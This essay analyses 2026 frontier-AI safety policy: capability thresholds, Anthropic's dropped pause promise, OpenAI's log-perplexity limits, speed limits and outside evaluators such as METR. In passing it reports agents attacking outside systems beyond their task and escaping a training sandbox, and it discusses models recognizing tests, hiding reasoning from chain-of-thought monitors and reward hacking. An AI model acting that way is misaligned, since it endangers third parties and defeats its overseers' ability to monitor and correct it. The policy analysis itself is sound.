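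Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of speed, so that a year brings two years' worth of progress. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. OpenAI's threshold is five times the 2024 pace, sustained for "several" months. If that meant six months, two and a half years' worth of progress would occur before OpenAI could be sure that the increase had lasted. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this is far too late. It also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation of models or said how many months "several" is, and proposes that developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months. That threshold would be the same for every developer, but METR would first have to find out how long people take to do many projects of that length.

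METR's October 2026 estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is close to Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's. But the uncertainty range includes values above and below Anthropic's threshold, and METR's comparison period may not match the one Anthropic's policy calls for. OpenAI has published a different kind of figure. Its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). That does not mean its models improve three times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

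Anthropic has found its own threshold hard to define. In July 2026 it clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI only made up for a slowdown in progress. For example, progress might have fallen to half its old speed without AI, and AI might restore it to full speed. AI would then contribute as much as if it had doubled the old speed, but overall progress would be no faster than before.

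### The precautions of 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Staff also had to make the case that a new model was far enough from each threshold. In May 2025 they could not make that case for Claude Opus 4. In one test, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%.

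Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4. It therefore switched on a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. These protections include better security against theft of the model, and smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that screen questions and answers for help with weapons.

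Eight weeks later OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability and added monitors to catch dangerous requests. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The company regards the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to draw out more of its abilities.

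A company has a good reason to test carefully if it must add safeguards whenever its tests fail to rule out danger. If it had to act only on proof of danger, it could release the model unchanged after inconclusive tests.

### Judging models when the tests run out

By February 2026, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so well on automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer show it was below the company's threshold, which was then the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. According to the model's system card, the developer's published report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

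On a related question, five of the 16 answered that the model could already do this or probably would with three months of such work. Anthropic contacted all five and found that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some of these corrections may have been right, but rechecking only these five answers could lower the number and not raise it. The survey also counted only people who thought replacement more likely than not, so if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the count would still have been zero.

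Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold required judgments "more subjective than we would like", and published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that the company's original commitments would probably have required it to pause AI development.

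Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. As well as checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, its staff assess the overall level of risk and argue for their assessment, based on what the models can do, how they tend to behave and which safeguards would catch them. In the August 2026 report, they judged that misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, pose a low risk. Much of their argument depends on the claim that current models are bad at acting covertly, so monitoring would probably catch them.

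*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises Anthropic for revealing so much but finds this argument too confident. Most of the evidence comes from tests, which a model good at hiding things might recognize. Anthropic also failed to notice for some time that models under test had open internet access. Mowshowitz also worries that the reworded threshold for new biological weapons covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of the report but did not. Anthropic's policy requires such a review only if a model has passed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

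Mowshowitz expects a company to reword its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model seems dangerous but is technically below it. If he is right, the thresholds still influence what companies do, but a rival cannot use them to predict when a company will stop.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, would reach its Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. By September 1 it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September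 3.

The Preparedness Framework called for a halt at this level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached it. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on August 18, when *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. The threshold thus did burden OpenAI. But the system card came less than four weeks after the first warning, and OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were enough when it already had a model to release.

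### How much doubt is too much

Whether "cannot rule it out" is a workable rule depends on what the company must do next. A precaution is worth taking when

*q* × *H* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* the harm that the precaution would then prevent, and *c* its cost. Suppose the harm is 100. Classifiers that cost 1 are worth adding if the chance is above 1%, but a halt that costs 30 is worth it only above 30%. A company that halted whenever it had any doubt would never release a capable model, while one that added classifiers whenever it had any doubt would lose little.

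The company's own calculation is different because most of the harm would fall on other people. If it counts only a tenth of the harm, it will add classifiers when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%. It will never halt, even if it is certain that the model is dangerous, because halting costs 30 and the company expects to lose only 10. The precautions companies took in 2025 are therefore weak evidence that they would halt when halting was expensive. Similarly, the students in Magdeburg gave their cheap chips much more readily than their expensive ones.

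Better tests may not show in time whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, but passing them does not prove that the models are dangerous. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

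A company could state in advance what probability of danger would trigger each response, for example adding classifiers at 1% and halting at 20%. Experts would have to estimate those probabilities and would often disagree, but outsiders could see whether the company had changed its standard or only its estimate. A company that promises to rule out danger will eventually have to halt or change the promise, because tests of dangerous capabilities cannot rule out danger once its models pass them easily.

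### When a rival goes ahead

OpenAI's revised safety framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protections. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the framework, with some praising OpenAI for publishing it at all. A few months earlier, Google DeepMind had warned that it might not adopt its own measures unless other companies adopted similar ones.

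Suppose one company's safeguards rate 3 out of 10 and two others start at 8. If both of the careful companies have a clause like OpenAI's, each can drop to 4 without breaking a promise. They can't drop to 3, because the clause requires them to stay ahead of the careless company, but that company's level still determines how far they can drop. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company judges for itself whether it has met the condition.

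Such a clause could in principle discourage the first company from cutting its safeguards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps pacing because it knows that if it races, the other will too. But that threat works only if the first company can foresee the response and would be harmed by it. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, welcomes conditional promises but objects that a similar provision at Anthropic only relaxed the company's commitments. Mengesha also connects company policies to the climate games and argues that cooperation collapses when either the threshold or its consequences are uncertain. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, only uncertainty about the threshold made cooperation collapse.

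Anthropic's current policy has promises that work in the other direction. They apply once it has, or will soon have, a model past its automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will at least match their precautions, and delay if it needs time to do so.

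The first promise resembles the case in Fudenberg and Koh's model where the leader slows down while the follower catches up, and the second resembles the case where two firms pace together. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. It would also need strong evidence about its competitors' precautions, which may require outside assessors.

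### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

These conditional promises replaced a much simpler one in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to hold back any model for which it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It gave three main reasons for the change: the uncertain test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for future models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

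Anthropic also argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the paused company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It now lists the measures it will take regardless of what other companies do, and separately lists stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that these goals are not hard commitments, though Anthropic accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

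Models of the race partly support each side. Holding back alone achieves nothing in Tan's model, which fits Anthropic's argument, but it slightly reduces the danger in Roussel and colleagues' model. Neither model includes what Anthropic might learn from staying at the frontier, or how rivals might respond if it stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others kept going, had not yet arisen, so nobody knows whether a pause would have shamed any competitors into joining.

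The change also affects how far rivals can trust any company's promise. A promise to pause regardless of what competitors do is most valuable when they are racing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected competitors to race. In its defense, a promise that everyone expects a company to break is worth little, and Anthropic changed its policy openly instead of quietly ignoring it.

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cite the February decision among their reasons. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with people who want AI to develop faster. By November 24 the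 organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures. Breaking a safety promise can evidently damage a company's reputation, but the statement came almost nine months after the decision, and the signers who want faster AI may have had reasons unrelated to pausing.

### Can separate thresholds be a focal point?

The companies have converged on which dangers to watch. Anthropic hoped that its first policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added similar protections against biological weapons within eight weeks of each other, although they had worded their thresholds differently. They did not need to share an exact threshold, because each could bear the burden of the protections whether or not the other followed.

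Agreeing on where to stop is harder. OpenAI's staff cannot tell from Anthropic's policy when Anthropic would stop, because that depends on private tests, Anthropic executives' judgment and wording that may change. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Each revision may have made the policy more accurate, but together they made it harder for anyone else to treat the stopping point as fixed.

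Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would act together when a model crossed a threshold. It now concedes that this mostly did not happen, because the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies would file their if-then plans in a standard form, perhaps with a bond they would lose if they failed to act. Regulators could then compare the plans before a crisis. The companies would still need a common way to tell when a model had reached a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and compatible national and international standards.

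## Limits proposed by OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about a problem that no company could solve by setting its own thresholds. The signers wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow all of them down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not propose a limit.

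Amodei signed the letter, as did Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and OpenAI's Pachocki. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public letter can make each developer more confident that the others would hold back too, although signing this one did not commit any company to slow down.

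### From a request to a measure

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up AI research around that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling advanced AI from that year's weak models. He argued that with today's models, an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

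The first of his three steps, giving outside evaluators continuing access to the company, was the only one Anthropic could take alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He warned that some coordination among companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

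That month, according to Constantin, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. In September OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". At a Salesforce conference, Altman said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. Taken literally, that would require the kind of unconditional promise that Anthropic had dropped in February.

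On November 22, Pachocki (2026) made a more specific proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggesting that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and use it to set shared limits. He also published OpenAI's own scores, although he knew this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. Altman and Brockman backed the measure on November 30. On December 4, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on log-perplexity.

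Players in Dannenberg and colleagues' climate game seemed to trust early contributions more than proposals, which cost nothing to make. OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing scores, and Anthropic did the same 12 days later. This is a promising start, but a company gives up much more by delaying a model.

### How to calculate log-perplexity

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures only how well the model predicts tokens after pretraining.

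Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token. After seeing "I", the model gives "really" a probability of 20%. It then gives "like" 50% and "chocolate" 5%. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

(−ln 0.20 − ln 0.50 − ln 0.05) / 3 = (1.61 + 0.69 + 3.00) / 3 = 1.77

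A model that gave "chocolate" 10% instead would score 1.54. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right word 100% would score zero.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. Code is more predictable than conversation, so the scores are lower than in the example. The table includes figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and, for GPT-4.5, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column converts each score into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next token.

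| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| An unnamed OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki's window for new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that as the scores fell, OpenAI's models became able to hold fluent conversations, then match experts in cybersecurity, and most recently solve open problems in mathematics. The mathematics results began at a score of about 0.76. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives the same score for the unnamed model. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. He does not know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them yet.

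### How soon models could reach the window

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores in OpenAI's figures for METR. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further improvement in prediction takes more compute than the last.

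If the score kept falling from 0.76 at the faster rate, it would reach 0.70 in less than five months and 0.68 in about six. At the old rate, it would take almost three years to reach 0.70. Developers who want to agree on a limit before anyone enters the window therefore need to know whether the recent acceleration will last.

The data cannot settle that, because the faster trend covers less than a year and only one company. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. The slow trend before 2026 therefore averages one early drop with a long period of little change.

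OpenAI may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that the company struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together at once. Delayed gains that arrived together would produce the bend in METR's chart even if AI had contributed little to the research. The fall to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. At that rate, the figure would reach 0.70 in another year and a half.

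The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Newer models train more on code, so a test on code could make them look better than they are at predicting text in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found some evidence against this. In models that anyone can download, scores on code, web pages and other text correlated strongly. But OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and its own models might not follow the same pattern.

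### A limit tied to monitoring

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what researchers must achieve before anyone exceeds it. Developers would then set a second limit with another requirement, and so on. His limits would be based on log-perplexity "and other measurements", so they need not depend on a single score.

Pachocki's example of a requirement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, often another AI model, reads this text for signs of cheating or harmful plans. Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing models to become less reliable as capabilities grow, while models get better at recognizing tests. Without better methods, a developer that went ahead might be unable to tell whether its next model was dangerous.

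This design would let developers coordinate without knowing where the danger begins, which the students in Magdeburg could not do. Developers would need to agree on how good their monitoring was, and stop when it was no longer good enough for a more capable model. As in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, advances in safety would determine how quickly they could move.

But judging the monitoring may be just as hard. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Suppose a new monitor catches 95 of 100 cheating attempts that researchers plant in a test. The researchers would still not know how many it would catch if a more capable model recognized the test or invented a new way to hide its reasoning. Developers eager to continue could accept 95% as success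 even if more cautious ones wanted another year of tests.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman present the limits as a way to control how far AI exceeds human ability. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and as people themselves become more capable. Altman and Brockman call log-perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

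### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei prefers to limit how fast AI improves itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development. He still rejects halting AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

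Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one speed limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to work on alignment and on protecting the model from theft.

The effect of the waiting period depends on how quickly each generation of models follows the last. If a company takes six months to get from one generation to the next, a 14-day delay adds about 8% to that time. If AI cut that time to two weeks, the same delay would halve the company's speed. Even if AI could design its successor in an hour, the company could not produce more than 26 generations a year. The rule would therefore slow development most in the runaway feedback loop that Amodei fears.

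A speed limit can be useful even if nobody knows where the danger threshold is. It gives researchers more time to notice problems before a developer reaches the threshold, but it doesn't stop the developer from eventually crossing it. Pachocki's limit would stop developers at a certain level until monitoring improved, which would keep them below the threshold if they set the limit low enough. Companies could adopt both limits.

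### Scores that look comparable but are not

Manheim's main objection to Pachocki's proposal is that log-perplexity depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's negative log-probabilities for the whole passage add up to 900. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90 (900 divided by 1,000), while one that splits it into 1,300 scores 0.69 and appears to be inside Pachocki's window.

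Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on the average per token would make them look closer to the line than they are. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy and that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule. They are right that the arithmetic is simple, since developers can divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov made a similar adjustment when comparing open models. Manheim answers that a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why a common rule needs changing to be fair to them.

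Kaplan's figures also come from testing Anthropic's models on the company's own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels, as oaoage explains. A neutral organization could solve this by testing every company's models on the same secret text. It would have to replace the text regularly, because a model that was trained on it will predict it too well.

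### Equal scores, unequal abilities

Two models can differ greatly in what they can do even if they have the same score on the same scale. Kaplan compared OpenAI's scores with AECI, an index of overall capability where higher is better. The table gives the figures oaoage reports.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
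| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on pretraining scores below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and the pretraining score does not measure this extra training. The capability gap is smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

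Pachocki acknowledges this limitation and wants to combine log-perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he worries that if a limit were based on loss, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its developers did not intend, such as cheating on a test and concealing it.

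Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he calculated that capability among models with equal log-perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on another capability index, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models. A cap might therefore slow progress to about 52% of its present speed, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%.

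That would still be a considerable slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace along the safety line may move at half speed or faster if safety research advances quickly enough. But Ivanov treats halving the speed as the most that a cap could achieve. His figures describe companies that were free to improve pretraining, and companies that could not would probably find more ways to improve their models after pretraining. The trend among open models also may not hold for OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

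### Doing badly on purpose

Companies usually want their models to score well, but under a cap they would want a higher log-perplexity. Stein-Perlman thinks they could easily raise it while barely reducing the abilities they care about. Suppose a developer trains a model to give a 10% probability to a meaningless token that never appears in real text. The model then has to reduce the probability of every real token by a tenth, which raises its log-perplexity by

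−ln 0.9 = 0.105

A model that should have scored 0.70 would now score about 0.81. When deploying the model, the developer could block the meaningless token and recover nearly everything it had given up.

An inspector who examined the model's predictions would catch this trick, but there are subtler ones, such as leaving out training data that resembles the test. Manheim replies that log-perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, except when a developer sabotages it on a particular test. A shared limit would give developers a reason to do that, so inspectors would need to see how developers trained their models as well as the final scores.

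### Measures that cover more of the work

Stein-Perlman objects to limits on finished models in general, because researchers at companies that stop at the limit can still keep finding better training methods. Capability could then jump when the limit rises, or when somebody steals those methods and ignores the limit. He would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to specify what such a limit would cover. Counting all of a company's compute would be simplest and hardest to evade, but it would restrict safety research. They therefore exempt some safety and product work, and count doubtful cases as capability research. Their limit would cover reinforcement learning and experiments as well as pretraining, and developers would not have to agree on how capable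 each model was. Developers would still argue about exemptions, since a company could describe an experiment that improves its models as safety research.

Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. These measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, but several depend on judgment. For example, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Combining measures would make cheating harder than it would be with log-perplexity alone, but it would also complicate setting a single limit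 that everyone recognizes.

### Who would check, and who would gain

None of OpenAI's proposals includes a number for the first limit. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman also do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's defenders can reply that companies need to agree on a measure before they debate a number. Altman hopes that discussing log-perplexity will help the companies develop the standards they promised in the White House accord.

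A shared limit might not protect the leader. Suppose the lower limit is 0.70, OpenAI is at 0.76 and a competitor is at 0.85. OpenAI would have to stop first, and the competitor could catch up in pretraining while OpenAI waited. This may be why Altman and Brockman want rules that apply to everyone.

Leading companies could still gain in other ways. They have more compute and staff for reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover, and they could push for a limit just above the next model they plan to release. The rule for crossing the limit also affects who benefits. Companies could all move on together if they had to wait until researchers somewhere developed a better monitor. If each company instead had to prove that its own monitoring was good enough, the ones with the largest safety teams would probably go first. Pachocki writes of "our ability" to understand and monitor AI, and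 Kaplan's summary refers to the labs' ability, but neither makes clear which rule would apply.

### A possible focal point

OpenAI's data do not show that a catastrophe becomes possible at 0.70 or 0.68. Pachocki extrapolated the window from earlier models whose abilities surprised people, and he expects "transformative" abilities there, which may be beneficial, dangerous or both. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. If people could not predict where useful abilities would appear, they have little reason to think they can use the scale to predict where a catastrophe becomes possible. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a choice rather than a measured danger threshold, even though people would measure compliance to two decimal places.

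One advantage of 0.70 as a focal point is that it is a round number at which OpenAI's chief scientist expects something important to happen. But it currently has that meaning only for OpenAI's models tested on OpenAI's code. Anthropic could reach 0.70 on its own test much earlier or later, and neither company could tell from that number alone whether the other had gone too far. They would need to test their models on the same text, count it the same way, and have somebody else run the test.

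A common scale would also help companies that never agreed on a limit, because each could see whether the others were speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms need this information in order to pace. Scores that companies publish months after training a model would come too late, but promptly reported figures on unreleased models could let a rival respond before the lead became too large. The prospect of that response would have to deter companies from crossing the line, since neither Pachocki nor Altman and Brockman have proposed any other penalty.

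## Shared evaluations among developers and states

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured log-perplexity on their own models with their own code, so neither can use the other's score to check whether the other has kept a promise. In a shared evaluation, developers or governments test each other's models, run the same tests together, or give the same outside evaluator access to their models.

Shared evaluations could help developers and states determine how capable a model is, how close that capability is to the danger threshold, and whether a rival is keeping its commitments. Better tests can settle the first and last of these without reducing uncertainty about where the threshold is.

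Suppose two developers agree to stay below 100 on a capability scale. They think the danger threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 180, and each can only guess that the other's best model scores between 70 and 110. An inspector then tests both models and reports scores of 94 and 96. Each developer now knows that the other has kept its promise, and regular tests would quickly reveal a breach. But the stronger model still has a 16% chance of being past the danger threshold, and each further point adds one percentage point of risk.

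### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results that August. Each company switched off some of its outer safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority and resisted attempts to get around their rules, and whether they made up facts or schemed against their users.

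Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Claude models made few false statements in one test of factual accuracy because they refused up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused less often and made more mistakes.

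The exercise showed that close competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic can test each other's models without giving away much. It showed less about the race to develop AI, because the models were already on sale and most of the tests measured behavior rather than dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also warned that the comparisons were not exact, since each company knew its own models far better than the other's. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety tests.

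### Joint tests by governments

Government AI institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In their first joint test, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, multilingual ability and a tendency to make things up. They found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results.

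In the second exercise, members tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Swahili, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. In the third, in July 2025, they tested AI agents for fraud, hacking ability and leaks of sensitive information.

The joint exercises were mainly experiments in how to test. The institutes used models that anyone could download or buy, and they did not try to find out whether any developer was approaching a danger threshold or had broken a promise. But governments that want to enforce a common limit will need to get the same result from the same model, and the first exercise showed that even friendly institutes cannot assume they will.

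### An outside assessor at Anthropic

METR has had much deeper access. For its assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

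The main evidence was Anthropic's capability index, AECI, whose scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the speedup was only 1.4 times. The difference may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or that its models are less tuned to tests than other companies'. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

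*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. Rivals reading only the public version would have thought Anthropic was moving more slowly than it was.

METR and Anthropic still disagreed about how close Anthropic's models were to being dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen the private report and much other internal data, so more access would not necessarily have settled the disagreement.

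An earlier review, in May, had a similar result. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a survey of 16 employees. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate an important field of research.

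### What embedded evaluators can see

On October 15, Anthropic announced that METR would have continuing access as an embedded evaluator. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks and can use internal tools and systems to roughly the same extent as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with that team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees but accepts free use of the companies' models.

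Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing a report, but it can make METR remove some kinds of sensitive information. For the October assessment, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR could say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it could freely share its overall conclusions. An evaluator could therefore tell rivals that a company is below the agreed line even if all the evidence stayed secret.

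The evaluators depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic had said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators would monitor measures such as how it divides its compute. But midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how much compute went to safety and how much to capabilities. A limit on companies' compute for capability research would need this check.

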